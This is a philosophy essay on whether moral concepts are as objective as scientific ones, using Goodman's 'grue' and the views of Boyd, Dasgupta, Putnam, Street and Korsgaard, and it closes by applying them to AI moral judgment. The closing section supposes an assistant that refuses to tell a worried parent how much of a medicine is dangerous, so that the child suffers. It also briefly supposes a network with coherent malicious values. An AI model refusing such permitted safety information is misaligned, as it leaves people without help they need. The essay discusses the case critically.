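He describes how scientists choose between theories and doesn't try to explain why simple theories made true predictions. So he can deny that use makes "green" projectible without holding, as Lewis did, that green is objectively more natural than its rivals. His test would also exclude "grong", since a court applying that word would need to know when someone first judged each act. But the test compares theories by their accuracy, and people who disagree about whether an act is wrong have no agreed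 measurement to check their theories against.

### Two ways to bring ethics and science together

All three replies reject premise 1, which was the rescue's basis for treating "green" and "cruel" alike. Without that premise, the objectivity of "cruel" needs a defense that does not rely on physics.

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, says one can reduce the apparent contrast between science and ethics by arguing either that science depends more on values and conventions than people think, or that ethics is more objective and empirical than people think. The argument from entrenchment takes the first approach, and Boyd takes the second. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, calls Boyd's essay the "classic manifesto" for Cornell realism, the view that moral properties are real and open to the same kind of inquiry as the properties scientists study.

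Boyd agrees with realists that a predicate is projectible (can support successful generalizations) only if it names a category that matches the causes of what scientists observe. He thinks John Locke was right to worry that there could be no general science of chemistry if people defined substances by how they look and feel, because hidden structure determines how substances behave.

Boyd argues that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Some of the properties may support others, or an underlying process may support them all. He calls this homeostasis, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. A predicate can therefore match a kind without having a neat definition like "water is H₂O". The members of an animal species share many features of anatomy and behaviour, partly because they interbreed, though no member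 need have every feature. Some populations fall between an old species and a new one, and a sharper definition would hide this fact about how species evolve. Health is another of Boyd's examples. Doctors can discover surprising facts about who is healthier than whom, yet some comparisons have no correct answer.

### Moral goodness as a cluster

Boyd suggests that moral goodness has the same structure:

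1. People have important needs, some physical and some psychological or social. The second group probably includes love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, artistic expression and recreation.
2. In moderation, satisfying some of these needs helps to satisfy others. Mutual respect, democracy, courtesy and access to education help to hold the cluster together.
3. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these human goods or strengthens whatever unites them.

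He compares moral choice to designing a car. Economy, comfort and performance can conflict, but a good engineer balances them, and better technology allows more of each.

If such a cluster exists, "good" is projectible for the same reason "healthy" is. Someone who learns that the people of a town have close friendships, good schools and mutual respect could reasonably expect them to have more control over their lives than people elsewhere, and could check whether they do. Boyd treats political history as evidence of this kind. He thinks people could not have understood how democracy supports the other goods until they had tried it, and that those early experiments helped them see what was distinctively wrong with slavery.

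This would explain, as Goodman's rules could not, why abolishing the legal category of illegitimacy was an improvement. The category damaged children's lives and relationships whether or not anyone at the time thought it unfair. But the case also shows that a category can pick out a real kind and still be unjust. In *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) extends the model of natural kinds to any social kind that is important in explanation or induction. "Illegitimate child" may well have been one, since it explained who inherited and who grew up poor. On Boyd's theory, the law was wrong because of what it did to people, and would be wrong even if the category supported excellent predictions.

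G. E. Moore's "open question" argument is an old objection to theories like this. A competent speaker can always ask whether pleasant things are good, so Moore concluded that "good" can't mean "pleasant", and that goodness isn't any natural property. As Freiman explains, Cornell realists answer that a definition can be true without being true by virtue of meaning. For example, people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O until chemists found out that it was.

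### Two clusters, two meanings of "good"

Moral Twin Earth is the most serious objection to Boyd, and Horgan and Timmons designed it with his theory in mind. Boyd holds that a word refers, roughly, to whatever tends over time to make what people say with it approximately true. Suppose that in one society deference, piety, strict rank and a fear of shame support each other as firmly as friendship and democracy do in ours, and that this cluster guides how its members use "good". On Boyd's theory, their word refers to their cluster and ours refers to ours, both clusters are projectible, and neither society is mistaken. Yet a reformer who tells them that their rigid ranks are not good seems to be disagreeing with them, not changing the subject.

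Boyd replies that two communities can define a word differently and still refer to the same thing, as chemists did when they held false theories about a substance. If the members of the ranked society are human, they too need friendship and some control over their lives. Frustrating those needs may produce resentment, secret attachments and attempts to escape, which could gradually change what people there are willing to call good. Their word "good" might have referred to the same cluster as ours all along, in which case they were mistaken about that cluster.

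This reply is plausible for human societies, but it depends on uncertain assumptions about psychology and history, and Boyd admits that his account rests on optimistic and disputed claims about human potential. The reply doesn't cover creatures with different needs. A realist could accept that such creatures are talking about something else, as Williamson does in his reply to Street. But someone who knows about both clusters could still ask which one to promote. Boyd's list of challenges to moral realism includes the worry that a fully rational being might learn every moral fact without finding any reason in them to act.

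On Boyd's theory, a network that learned "good" from biased labels could be mistaken even if it matched the labels perfectly, and its errors would show up in how people's lives went. If this defence of moral concepts succeeds, it doesn't need physics as a companion in guilt, because neither ethics nor physics has the alleged defect.

### Why theorize in natural properties?

Dasgupta attacked the realist account of physical concepts in *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018). He argued that modern metaphysicians can't explain why naturalness and similar notions are worth caring about. He proposed returning to something like Goodman's view, and called the world a "structureless mess" that people sort into their own categories.

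The challenge applies even if natural properties exist, because realists also have to explain why scientists do better to theorize in terms of natural properties than gratural ones, whatever anyone's interests are. If they answer that laws involve natural properties, "grulaws" involve gratural ones. If they answer that natural properties match the world's natural structure, gratural properties match its gratural structure. Lewis complained about other philosophers' terms that nobody gets mighty biceps just by being called "Armstrong". Similarly, calling a property "natural" doesn't explain why scientists should prefer it.

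One response is that the gratural counterparts are irrelevant. Sider attributes a simple version of it to an imaginary "Schafferian", because it develops a remark Jonathan Schaffer made in discussion, though Schaffer wouldn't put it this way himself. The Schafferian says that scientists should aim for laws, and that this is part of what "should" means. Dasgupta can answer that another community might use "shmould" for a relation that scientists bear to grulaws. The Schafferian replies that he was asking what scientists should aim for, and that what they shmould aim for is irrelevant to that question.

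Sider thinks any successful answer to Dasgupta must include this reply at some point, but that the Schafferian gives it too early. If "shmould" could serve just as well as "should", "scientists should aim for laws" may be true only because of an arbitrary choice of meaning. Sider raises the same objection to Strawson's defence of induction.

So Sider first tries to show that the rival meaning is worse. He favours the view that scientists ought to look for laws because they live in a world where the search tends to succeed, one that contains many true and simple generalizations about natural properties. The grue-speaker can define a matching notion of a world that suits her own search. But Sider argues that this notion is far less natural than his, and that a less natural rival doesn't threaten objectivity. He thinks a realist may then ignore "shmould" as a change of subject.

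He has no full theory of what makes an aim obligatory and assumes only that the correct theory will mention natural properties. His argument also uses naturalness to defend the importance of naturalness. He accepts this circularity because he wants to show that a realist can reasonably resist Dasgupta, and he doesn't expect to persuade someone with no prior sympathy for natural properties.

This gives a moral realist limited help. Sider's reply could rule out "grong", but he says his argument doesn't require "ought" or other normative words to pick out especially natural properties. Comparing two serious moral theories for naturalness could therefore leave them tied.

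### Value without an explanation

Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, thinks realists should also answer Dasgupta on grounds that their opponents accept. He traces the challenge to explanatory normativity, his name for the principle that a property ought to feature in our theories only if something explains why it ought to. A realist can reject this principle and treat it as a basic fact that natural properties have epistemic value in themselves. Andrews says this fact needs no explanation because value a thing has in itself can't come from anything else.

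He then turns the challenge on anti-realists. If they say that the properties worth using are the ones we prefer, he asks why preference should matter. Labelling a property "preferred" doesn't show that it should guide our theories, any more than labelling it "natural" does. If they answer that preference matters because it explains the value, he asks why having an explanation should matter. Anti-realists must either keep explaining or accept something as valuable without explanation, in which case they can't fault realists for doing the same.

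Andrews is right that explanations of value have to stop somewhere, but the realist has more to explain than a follower of Goodman does. Goodman's follower can say that we use the categories we prefer and that no further fact makes this correct. She claims no authority over people with other preferences. The realist, however, claims that people who theorize with "grue" are making a mistake, whatever they prefer.

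A grue-speaker can also copy Andrews's position by saying that gratural properties have value of their own and that this has no explanation. Andrews can reply that she is wrong, since allowing unexplained values doesn't mean accepting every proposed value. But he has no argument against her, and he admits that we might be mistaken about which properties are natural. In ethics, likewise, a moral realist may say that cruelty is simply bad, and a defender of the old inheritance law may say that legitimate birth simply matters.

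### Objectivity as a normative notion

In his 2025 essay, Dasgupta goes further and argues that irreducible norms are part of what objectivity is. His argument concerns objectivity of category first. For "green" to be an objective category, it must be right to think in terms of green things, and right independently of us. Suppose a realist says that it is right because green is a natural property. Dasgupta then imagines a community of "Gruesters", who think in terms of grue, and argues in four steps:

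1. Perhaps thinking in natural terms is right because it makes our lives go well. But the Gruesters' lives might go better with gratural terms, so this would make "green" right only for us.
2. Perhaps thinking in natural terms is right whatever anyone's interests are. But the Gruesters may have their own concept, "gright", which applies to gratural concepts as "right" applies to natural ones. It is then just as independent of everyone's interests that "grue" is gright.
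3. Something must therefore favour natural concepts over gratural ones without relying on our existing word "right". Dasgupta calls this further fact normative significance.
4. Normative significance can't reduce to an ordinary fact. If naturalness matters because it has some feature N, then graturalness has a matching feature G, and we have to ask why N matters more than G. The questions end only if something matters without owing this to anything else.

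D. M. Armstrong's theory of universals meets the same difficulty. Armstrong held that only some properties correspond to universals, which are real entities that different things can share. There may be a universal for green and none for grue, so a grue-speaker can't simply invent a matching one. But the existence of a universal for green doesn't give anyone a reason to think in terms of green. Dasgupta concludes that the metaphysics never justified the preference for green, and that a realist might as well say directly that some ways of thinking are right.

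He extends the conclusion to the objectivity of truth, which presupposes a boundary between the thinker and the world. Suppose someone correctly judges that a figure is square. She then has the odd property of being such that the figure is square. We count this as a fact about the figure, but another community might count it as a fact about her, and so say that the truth of her judgment depends on the thinker. If nothing makes our boundary the right one, "independent of the thinker" means only independent of what we happen to include in the thinker.

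This last step challenges the claim that emeralds would have been green whatever people had projected. Dasgupta doesn't deny such claims in their ordinary sense, since truths can still be independent of us by the line we draw between what depends on us and what doesn't. He denies that this kind of independence gives us the world "as it is in itself". A scientist who only wants to know whether her attitudes affect an electron's charge can still answer no.

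### A parity argument by entailment

Dasgupta's account of objectivity makes possible a second parity argument, which doesn't mention past use at all:

1. Some scientific judgments, such as "electrons are negatively charged", are fully objective.
2. A judgment is fully objective only if some ways of thinking are right independently of us.
3. Their being right in this way is an irreducibly normative fact.
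4. So there are irreducibly normative facts.
5. So nobody who accepts the full objectivity of science can reject objective morality on the ground that there are no such facts.

In Lillehammer's terms, this is an argument by entailment, whereas the comparison between "green" and "cruel" was an analogy. It doesn't depend on whether people have projected moral words as often as physical ones, or whether observation tests them as severely. The argument also avoids Cowie's reply to the standard argument about reasons for belief, which is that such reasons may just be facts about probability. If Dasgupta's fourth step is sound, no ordinary fact of that kind could make one set of concepts right.

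Dasgupta defends the second and third premises but rejects the first. He has independent reasons to deny that irreducible norms exist, so he draws the deflationary conclusion that full objectivity doesn't exist in physics or ethics. He recognizes that others may reason in the opposite direction, and tells readers committed to objectivity that they are also committed to irreducible norms.

Sider would reject the third premise. He thinks it is enough that the realist's concepts are natural and the Gruesters' are not. He considers it absurd to demand an asymmetry with no counterpart of any kind, because any two sets of claims are symmetrical in some respect. Dasgupta would answer that if naturalness settles how people ought to think, it was already a normative notion. The dispute is then about whether a realist may treat naturalness as having authority without counting that authority as a further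 fact.

Williamson offers a way to avoid the second premise. He holds that every meaningful predicate expresses a property, however unnatural, and that a moral realist needs only mind-independent truths that use such predicates. Mathematicians reason about all properties of numbers in this way without checking whether any are natural. Williamson also counts properties as identical if they necessarily belong to the same things. So if torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong, then torturing children for fun and wrongly torturing children for fun are the same property, and asking whether that property is "really" normative confuses words with what they describe. Dasgupta can accept much of this, because his argument concerns which ways of thinking are right and, he says, doesn't need properties at all. But someone who wants only Williamson's kind of realism can leave open which ways of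 thinking are right, and can accept the deflationary conclusion without giving up anything she cares about.

### From norms of inquiry to moral norms

Even if the entailment argument succeeds and there are irreducible norms about which concepts to use, moral norms don't follow from them. A doctor who studies pain by torturing patients might classify the injuries correctly, project only the right predicates and draw no unwarranted conclusion. He would break no norm about how to conceive of the world, and the requirement to think in terms of pain doesn't include a requirement to prevent it.

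The norms of scientific inquiry can ground only a small part of morality. Scientists depend on each other's results, so these norms plausibly forbid faking data or silencing critics, which are also moral wrongs. But the doctor could publish honest results and welcome criticism from his colleagues while continuing to torture patients. And if scientists must be honest only because dishonesty leads to error, the rule doesn't cover lies that do no damage to inquiry.

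A more promising question is whether "wrong" is itself one of the concepts that are right independently of us. If it were, ardent realists would have a fact that favours our "ought" over its twin, which Eklund's example seemed to rule out. Dasgupta's argument shows what such a fact would have to be like, but the objectivity of physics gives no reason to think it exists, because a physicist can describe every electron correctly without using "wrong" or any of its rivals.

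The entailment argument therefore helps moral realists only against opponents who think both that science is fully objective and that irreducible norms are too strange to exist. Many people hold both views, and Mackie's complaint that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe depends on something close to this combination. Other opponents argue that evolution would have given us our moral beliefs whether or not they were true, and they can accept irreducible norms for science while remaining sceptics about morality.

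## Constructivist replies: objectivity within a practice

Constructivists can accept Goodman's premise, which realists reject, that "green" is the right category because of how people use it. They can still reach the rescue conclusion by using a weaker notion of objectivity. On this view, a practice's judgments are objective if its standards are strict enough that its own members can be shown to be wrong, even though people made those standards. Goodman and Hilary Putnam applied versions of this idea to science as well as to other subjects. Sharon Street and Christine Korsgaard are constructivists about values, and their views don't depend on treating physics as a companion in guilt.

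### Many right versions of the world

*Ways of Worldmaking* (Goodman, 1978) begins with the sentences "The sun always moves" and "The sun never moves". Each is true under some frame of reference, which is a choice of what to treat as standing still. An astronomer can describe the sun's motion under any frame, but not without one. Goodman thought the same was true of description in general. Physicists, biologists and painters produce different "versions" of the world, and nobody can check a version by comparing it with a world that no one has described or perceived. He concluded that there are many right versions and no ready-made world for them to copy, a position he came to call irrealism.

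The sentences about the sun are easy to reconcile, because an astronomer can translate either into the other. Goodman found a harder case in geometry. In one system, every point consists of a vertical line and a horizontal line that cross, while in another, points aren't made of lines or anything else. Both systems work, but in a space that contains both points and lines, the two claims can't both be true. A mathematician could make only the neutral claim that each point *corresponds* to a pair of crossing lines, but that leaves open what a point is. Goodman argued that if we remove everything right versions disagree about, no neutral fact remains.

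He applied this to "green" and "grue" too. People who project "green" can admit that a class of grue things exists but treat it as trivial. To project "grue" instead would be "to make, and live in, a different world".

Goodman denied that this makes every version as good as every other. He thought people can't make a world by putting symbols together at random, any more than a carpenter can make a chair by joining pieces of wood at random. Roughly, people take a version to be true if it doesn't conflict with its own principles or with beliefs they refuse to give up, such as laws of logic and recent observations. But a true statement can still be the wrong one to use. In one of his examples, a guard with orders to shoot any captives who move shoots them all immediately and explains that they were moving rapidly around the sun. His explanation is true but uses the wrong frame of reference.

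On this account, the right categories for induction depend on practice, which people keep correcting. They adjust their rules and the inferences they accept to fit each other. If predictions that follow the rules fail, people may blame bad luck, but frequent or conspicuous failures can lead them to change the rules. Goodman describes good practice as "habit in continual revision under frustration and invention". For example, a merchant who wants to know the mixture in a barrel of grass seed stirs it and takes samples from several levels, though he can't prove that stirring will give him an accurate sample. For Goodman, justifying such a test mainly means showing that it is authoritative, in the sense that it fits the practice, rather than that it is reliable.

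He also insisted that a judgment can be relative to a system without being subjective. When a flight attendant walks down the aisle of a plane, a description of her motion that is right from a passenger's seat may be wrong from the control tower. But neither the passenger nor the controller can make a description right just by believing it.

Goodman took his examples from science, perception and the arts, and the book contains no theory of ethics. A defender of parity could extend his account by saying that "cruel" is the right category because it fits a practice with its own standards, and that people can misapply it by those standards.

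### Truth within a framework

Catherine Elgin, who wrote a book with Goodman, explains why such relativity might be harmless. In *Nominalism, realism and objectivity*, Elgin (2019) argues that theories refract the world rather than reflect it undistorted, and that we can define truth only within a theoretical framework. She thinks objectivity survives because an assertion refers, perhaps tacitly, to the framework in which the speaker claims it is true. For example, someone who says that the sun is moving means that it is moving relative to some frame, and whether it is moving relative to that frame doesn't depend on who is listening.

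Elgin argues in her earlier essay "The Relativity of Fact and the Objectivity of Value" that factual judgments, like value judgments, depend on systems of categories that people devised for their own purposes. If facts can be objective despite this, values can be too.

Money shows how much objectivity a framework can provide. Baghramian, in *Constructed Worlds, Contested Truths*, discusses John Searle's account, on which a piece of metal is a coin only because people collectively treat it as one, through their rules and expectations. Yet there are plain truths about money, and someone who thinks he has fifty euros in the bank may be wrong.

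Elgin's argument therefore supports objectivity of truth but not objectivity of category. Under the present rules of football, a striker can be off-side whatever anyone thinks, and a critic of morality can say that "cruel" is the same kind of category. Judges who applied the old law of inheritance could be accurate about which children were illegitimate. If objectivity requires only truth within a framework, moral judgments can be objective, but so can judgments about table manners. A constructivist who wants more than this has to explain what makes one framework better than another.

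Goodman thought that arguing for a system of categories was "less like arguing than selling". An advocate shows what the system can do, such as reveal connections and remove confusions. A reformer could have argued this way against the category of illegitimacy, by showing that treating all children alike would be simpler and more coherent. But a judge who preferred the old category could have rejected this argument without making any mistake about the facts.

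### Did people make the stars?

Israel Scheffler, a Harvard colleague of Goodman, objected to Goodman's talk of making worlds. De Donato-Rodríguez (2009) explains in *Construction and Worldmaking* that Scheffler found two meanings of "world" in Goodman's book. If a world is a version, people obviously make worlds, because they write theories and paint pictures. If a world is what a version describes, Goodman seems to imply that people made the stars by inventing the word "star", which Scheffler thought absurd.

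Goodman replied that "not all making is a matter of molding mud". People make a constellation by grouping certain stars together, and he thought they make stars in a similar way, by drawing some boundaries and not others. When critics asked how people could have made things older than themselves, he answered that people make a version of the world whose space and time contain those things.

According to de Donato-Rodríguez, Putnam accepted something like this for the Big Dipper but not for stars. Anyone who learns what "the Big Dipper" means learns which stars belong to it. But an astronomer can't turn a newly discovered object into a star by calling it one. Putnam allowed that the boundaries of "star" are partly conventional, and Goodman thought this was hard to reconcile with treating stars as a natural kind.

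Paul Boghossian made similar objections in his 2006 book *Fear of Knowledge*. He argued that there were mountains a million years ago, before anyone could describe them, so at least one fact doesn't depend on people. He also argued that if people cut the world into objects as a cook cuts biscuits out of dough, there has to be some material, like the dough, that they didn't make. *Against relativism* (2022), a handout for a university course on metaphysics, defends Goodman against both objections. A follower of Goodman can accept that there is something out there, and deny only that it has definite properties which our descriptions match more or less closely. He can also agree that it is false to call a giraffe a tree, because it is false in our classification of plants and animals.

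Other critics accuse Goodman of confusing the word "star" with the stars themselves. Baghramian replies that this begs the question, because the critics assume the ready-made world of stars, separate from language, that Goodman denies. But one can distinguish a word from a star without any theory of ready-made worlds, because a star has properties, such as heat, that a word lacks. Goodman himself accepted that a version and its world are different.

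The replies make Goodman's claim less absurd, but also weaker than it first sounds. He can say that there were mountains before there were people, because this belongs to our best version of the Earth's history. Robert Schwartz, whom de Donato-Rodríguez cites, compares making a world with baking a cake. Once the cake is baked, the number of calories it contains doesn't depend on the baker. Irrealism is then only the claim that nothing in the world makes any one version the only correct one. The parity argument depends only on this claim, and someone can believe that nothing in the world favours "green" over "grue" without believing that people helped make emeralds.

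### Whether long use can make any category right

Defenders of morality face a more serious charge, that any category would become right if people used it for long enough. de Donato-Rodríguez answers a version of this charge with an example from Carl Hempel. Suppose people measured time by the Dalai Lama's pulse. The speed of every process in nature would then depend on his health, and nobody could state simple laws of physics. Even if people used this clock for centuries, it would still be a bad one for scientific purposes.

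A moral practice can fail in a similar way. If people counted as wrong whatever displeased the king that morning, nobody could make plans or rely on an agreement. But this kind of failure doesn't explain what was wrong with the old law of inheritance, which was stable, easy to apply and useful to the people who supported it.

Goodman had a further reply, which his entrenchment rules did not provide. Goodman pointed out that what people find most acceptable at one time may later become unacceptable. He suggested that *total and permanent* acceptability was a sufficient condition of rightness, though nobody could ever establish that a version had it. On this account, the long use of "illegitimate" did not guarantee that it was right, because people eventually stopped accepting it. (Goodman and Elgin replaced this treatment of truth and acceptability with a very different one in their 1988 book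 *Reconceptions*.)

Wolfgang Künne objected that intelligent creatures with very poor senses might permanently accept a false theory because they could never detect its errors. Goodman thought that if a belief were totally and permanently credible, no difference between it and the truth could ever matter to us.

This answer is much less convincing in ethics. A society might train all its children to accept hereditary rank so effectively that even those at the bottom never object. The system of ranks might be permanently acceptable, but the children at the bottom would still go hungry, and this would matter to them whether or not they thought it unjust. A constructivist could say that hunger is the kind of "frustration" that should lead people to revise a practice. But this adds the moral standard that a practice must be justifiable to the people it harms, which the society's own practice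 may not include.

Harvey Siegel raised a similar problem about Goodman's philosophy as a whole. If standards of rightness belong to particular versions, the standards that favour Goodman's view belong to only one version of philosophy, and other versions may reject them. De Donato-Rodríguez replies that this doesn't make all philosophies equally acceptable. People can judge the standards at one level by those at a higher level, and so on without end. This regress may be harmless, but it never reaches a standard that everyone has to share.

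### Putnam's dispute with Bernard Williams

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams tried to explain why science might have such a standard and ethics might not. Putnam sets out and attacks this view in *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*.

Williams accepted that "Grass is green" is true, but thought it described grass from the local perspective of creatures with eyes like ours. Investigators from another planet might have no use for the word "green". He contrasted such descriptions with an "absolute conception of the world", which uses only concepts that any determined investigators would eventually agree on, whatever their senses and interests, because that is how things are.

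Williams thought judgments that use words like "cruel" or "chaste" can be true but can't be part of the absolute conception. He also thought they were in a worse position than judgments about colour, because all human beings share the interests that colour words serve, while the interests behind moral words vary between societies and can conflict. He concluded that it is pointless to praise or condemn a way of life, such as that of the Aztecs, that is too distant to be a real option for us.

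This threatens parity even if "green" and "cruel" both depend on us, because on Williams's view "green" is not part of the absolute conception. A defender of parity would need to show that the concepts of fundamental physics depend on a perspective too. Putnam tried to show this with three arguments.

Putnam saw no evidence that scientists will converge on a single picture of the world. We can identify a stone with the collection of particles that make it up at each moment, or treat it as one thing that could have contained different particles. These can't be the same object, because a collection couldn't have had different members, yet choosing between them looks like choosing a language. Physicists can likewise treat points of space as individual things or as mere limits. The history of physics doesn't support convergence either. Newton's equations still describe gravity approximately,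 but Einstein replaced the picture behind them, and a later theory may replace Einstein's. Physicists could keep improving their equations forever without settling on one picture that explains them.

The second argument concerns correspondence. Williams thought investigators would agree on certain statements because those statements describe how things are. Putnam replied that this explains the agreement only if a real relation, independent of us, connects words with things. But fundamental physics doesn't explain how words refer to things. So if everything except physics is a matter of perspective, the idea of an absolute description is too.

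The first argument is better. It shows that Williams assumed something nobody has established, although it doesn't prove that scientists will never converge. The second argument moves too quickly from a description to the theory of how descriptions work. A chemist can describe a water molecule without mentioning the word "water" or explaining what connects the word to the liquid. Her description could therefore be independent of any local perspective even if a theory of reference is not. Williams later replied to Putnam along these lines.

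Putnam's third argument is that facts and values are too entangled for Williams to separate them. The Aztecs sacrificed people because they believed supernatural beings would otherwise be angry. Williams allowed us to call this belief false, but not the Aztec way of life wrong. Putnam asked why we may reject the belief but not the practice that depended on it.

The false belief undermines the Aztecs' reason for the sacrifices. But to conclude that the sacrifices were wrong, we also need the premise that killing people without a good reason is wrong. Science can correct the factual part of the argument without supporting this premise.

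Putnam's other example works better against Williams. An atheist may admire the Amish, a traditional Christian community, for their solidarity and helpfulness without sharing their religion. Putnam uses the case to argue that we don't have to accept or reject a distant way of life as a whole. He thought it was silly to ask whether the life of an eighteenth-century samurai, or our own, was right or wrong, but we can sensibly ask this about a particular feature of either.

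Putnam admitted that he couldn't explain in absolute terms how he knew that freedom of speech was better than the alternatives. He could only offer the arguments that ordinary people with liberal convictions offer. But he added that physics didn't explain how he knew anything else either. He thought that we can only see the world in ways that reflect our interests and values, yet we still have to regard some views and values as better than others. For him, it was "objectivity enough" that people can find objective answers to problems that arise at a particular time and place.

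### Bergström on acceptance and truth

*Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy* (Bergström 2002) criticizes arguments that Putnam made mainly in the 1980s. Putnam claimed that without values such as coherence and simplicity "we have no world and no facts". Bergström agrees that these values may influence which theories scientists accept, but denies that the facts depend on them. In his example, researchers may have accepted that smoking causes cancer partly because they value coherent theories. But if smoking does cause cancer, that is because of how our bodies work, "and not because we ought to reason in certain ways".

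The same distinction separates the history of "green" from the colour of emeralds, and a defender of morality can apply it to "wrong" too. But she then has to say what makes cruelty wrong, and facts about bodies don't obviously settle that in the way they settle whether smoking causes cancer.

Bergström also questions whether moral judgments meet Putnam's own standard for truth. Putnam then held that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions, and would not also be justified in accepting its opposite. Bergström argues that Putnam never showed that value judgments pass this test. Two people with all the relevant information might hold equally coherent values and still disagree. (Putnam gave up this theory of truth in the 1990s.)

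Putnam faulted Williams for assuming that scientists would converge, but his own theory of truth needed convergence about values, for which he had no better evidence. If we can't safely assume convergence in either science or ethics, the two are alike in that respect, but the likeness doesn't help a defender of moral truth. Science also has an advantage, because investigators with very different values can agree that Newton's equations are approximately correct.

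### Values that answer to a standpoint

Sharon Street, a constructivist about value, holds that a judgment about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own values together with the ordinary facts. Suppose a man values his health above everything else and doesn't know that drinking is damaging his liver. He has a reason to stop, and he is mistaken if he thinks otherwise, but only by a standard that comes from his own values.

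Allan Gibbard's imaginary Caligula is a difficult case for such views. He wants above all to make other people suffer, and his values are perfectly coherent. Street accepts that this Caligula would have most reason to torture people. She adds that he would be very unlike any real person, because people who enjoy cruelty usually have other values that conflict with it. On her view, we could still hate what he does and try to stop him, but we couldn't truthfully tell him that he had overlooked a reason.

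Street doesn't treat science in the same way, since she thinks evolution plausibly gave our ancestors true beliefs about dangers such as predators and cliffs. But in 2009 she extended her argument to reasons for *belief*, which she thinks also depend on the believer's attitudes. On a view like this, what someone should predict about the colour of the next emerald depends partly on standards she already accepts, even though the colour itself doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. A perfectly coherent grue-speaker would be in much the same position as Caligula. The view therefore puts ethics on a par with induction, but not with physics.

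Christine Korsgaard also thinks that values come from the standpoint of people who act, but she argues that some norms apply to anyone who acts at all. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in their conceptions of themselves, for instance as a parent, a doctor or a friend.
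3. They need some such conception because they are human beings who reflect on what to do. To treat any of these roles as a source of reasons, they must therefore value their own humanity.
4. Reasons are not private, so anyone who values her own humanity must also value other people's.

If this argument works, even a coherent Caligula is mistaken, because he acts for reasons while denying what makes having reasons possible. The fourth step is the hardest to defend, because Caligula could agree that his own humanity matters to him and still ask why he should care about anyone else's.

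David Enoch raised a different objection in 2006. Someone could ask why she should be an agent in Korsgaard's sense instead of a "shmagent", who does much the same things without being subject to the norms of agency. Defenders of Korsgaard's approach reply that anyone who asks for a reason is already acting as an agent. Enoch answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to care about winning it.

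Neither Street's view nor Korsgaard's depends on Goodman's. If someone proved that green is a natural property, Street could still say that Caligula's reasons depend on his values, and Korsgaard that he must respect humanity. Korsgaard also rejects the comparison between ethics and science that both Boyd and the parity argument rely on. She thinks we use moral concepts to stand for solutions to practical problems rather than to describe something we have found in the world. Her argument also gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", since people who project "grue" could reflect on their desires and respect each other as well as we do.

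### Accepting the standards and denying that any are correct

Someone can agree that people construct their standards but deny that any of those standards is correct. Dasgupta defends a view of this kind in "Practical Nihilism", forthcoming in *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*. He argues that there are no right or wrong answers to questions about what to do, who to be or what to value, and that all ways of living are on a par. This fits his wider view, as UC Irvine's *Objectivity as a Normative Notion* (2022) summarizes it, that objectivity requires irreducible norms and that no such norms exist.

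Dasgupta's paper developed partly out of a 2020 draft about the ethics of AI. He argued there that ethical questions depend on the question of which ethical concepts to use, and that this question has no right or wrong answer. Eklund's "ought" and "ought*" show how such an argument could go. If neither is the better concept to use, there is no correct answer about which to follow.

Philosophers use nihilism as a threat more often than they defend it. *Practical Nihilism*, an article with the same title as Dasgupta's paper, gives Korsgaard as an example. In another of her papers, she attacks the view that practical reason only tells us how to achieve our ends by placing it between nihilism and her own position. Such an argument won't persuade someone willing to accept nihilism.

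Street and a nihilist could agree on every fact about Caligula, including his values and what follows from them. Street would say that he has a reason to torture people, because she thinks a person's reasons follow from their values. The nihilist would say that torture meets Caligula's standard and fails ours, and that neither standard is correct. They disagree about whether meeting one's own standard is enough to have a reason. Mackie would have said that it isn't enough for morality, because he thought ordinary moral judgments claim an authority that no human construction could have.

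Putnam could reply that the nihilist is asking for the absolute answers that he gave up. We decide whether to allow free speech from our own standpoint, and we can't avoid thinking that some answers are better than others. The nihilist can accept that people deliberate this way, and she can still care about free speech, but she denies that people who deliberate differently are making a mistake.

In *No Point of View Except Ours?*, Elson thinks it makes sense to be upset about such a conclusion, although Williams suggested that such despair must be a self-pitying muddle. Many people hope for guidance that doesn't depend on luck, and for things that matter regardless of anyone's attitudes. On Street's view, by contrast, whether someone has a reason to be kind may depend on values she owes to her upbringing. Putnam's situated answers may be all the objectivity we can have, but they don't provide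 everything people wanted from objective morality.

### Whose standards apply to a network

The philosopher Klincewicz argues that the aims of a project to build AI that makes moral judgments depend heavily on prior views about what morality is. Constructivists would disagree about what it takes for a network to have the *right* concept of cruelty, even if they agreed about everything the network does.

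One obvious practice to judge a network by is that of the people who labelled its training examples. The network could match every label and still be wrong by that practice, because a practice includes ways of correcting mistakes as well as verdicts. Suppose a tired labeller marks friendly teasing as cruel, and the network learns to do the same. If the labellers would withdraw the label after discussing it, the network has copied their mistake. But if they share a prejudice that they would defend after any amount of discussion, a network that learned it would be right by their standards. Unlike Boyd, a constructivist could call that network wrong only by appealing to a wider practice or to a different standard.

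The wider practice may also contain disagreements. In the study of moral dilemmas in six languages, models agreed with local speakers much less in Hindi than in English. A follower of Goodman could say that the same verdict may be right in one community's version and wrong in another's, just as the same description of the flight attendant may be right from a seat and wrong from the tower. But once the passenger and the controller translate between their descriptions, they have no disagreement left. If two communities use the same assistant and disagree about whether it should answer a certain request, the developer can't decide what to do by translating between their moral words.

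Putnam would presumably ask about the particular request. If the assistant refuses to tell a worried parent how much of a medicine is dangerous, and the child suffers because of it, people from both communities may come to see the refusal as a mistake. People may resolve many disputes this way, because much of the disagreement concerns facts or consequences that nobody had considered. But sometimes they will agree about the consequences and still disagree about whether the assistant should help, and they may then have no shared standard for deciding.

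Street's theory also raises the question of whether the network has values of its own. If it doesn't, it has no standpoint that could give it reasons, and only the values of the people who build and use it are relevant. If it does, it could misjudge its own reasons, as the drinker does. But if its values were thoroughly malicious and coherent, like Caligula's, its harmful answers would not be mistakes by its own standards, even though they would be wrong by ours.

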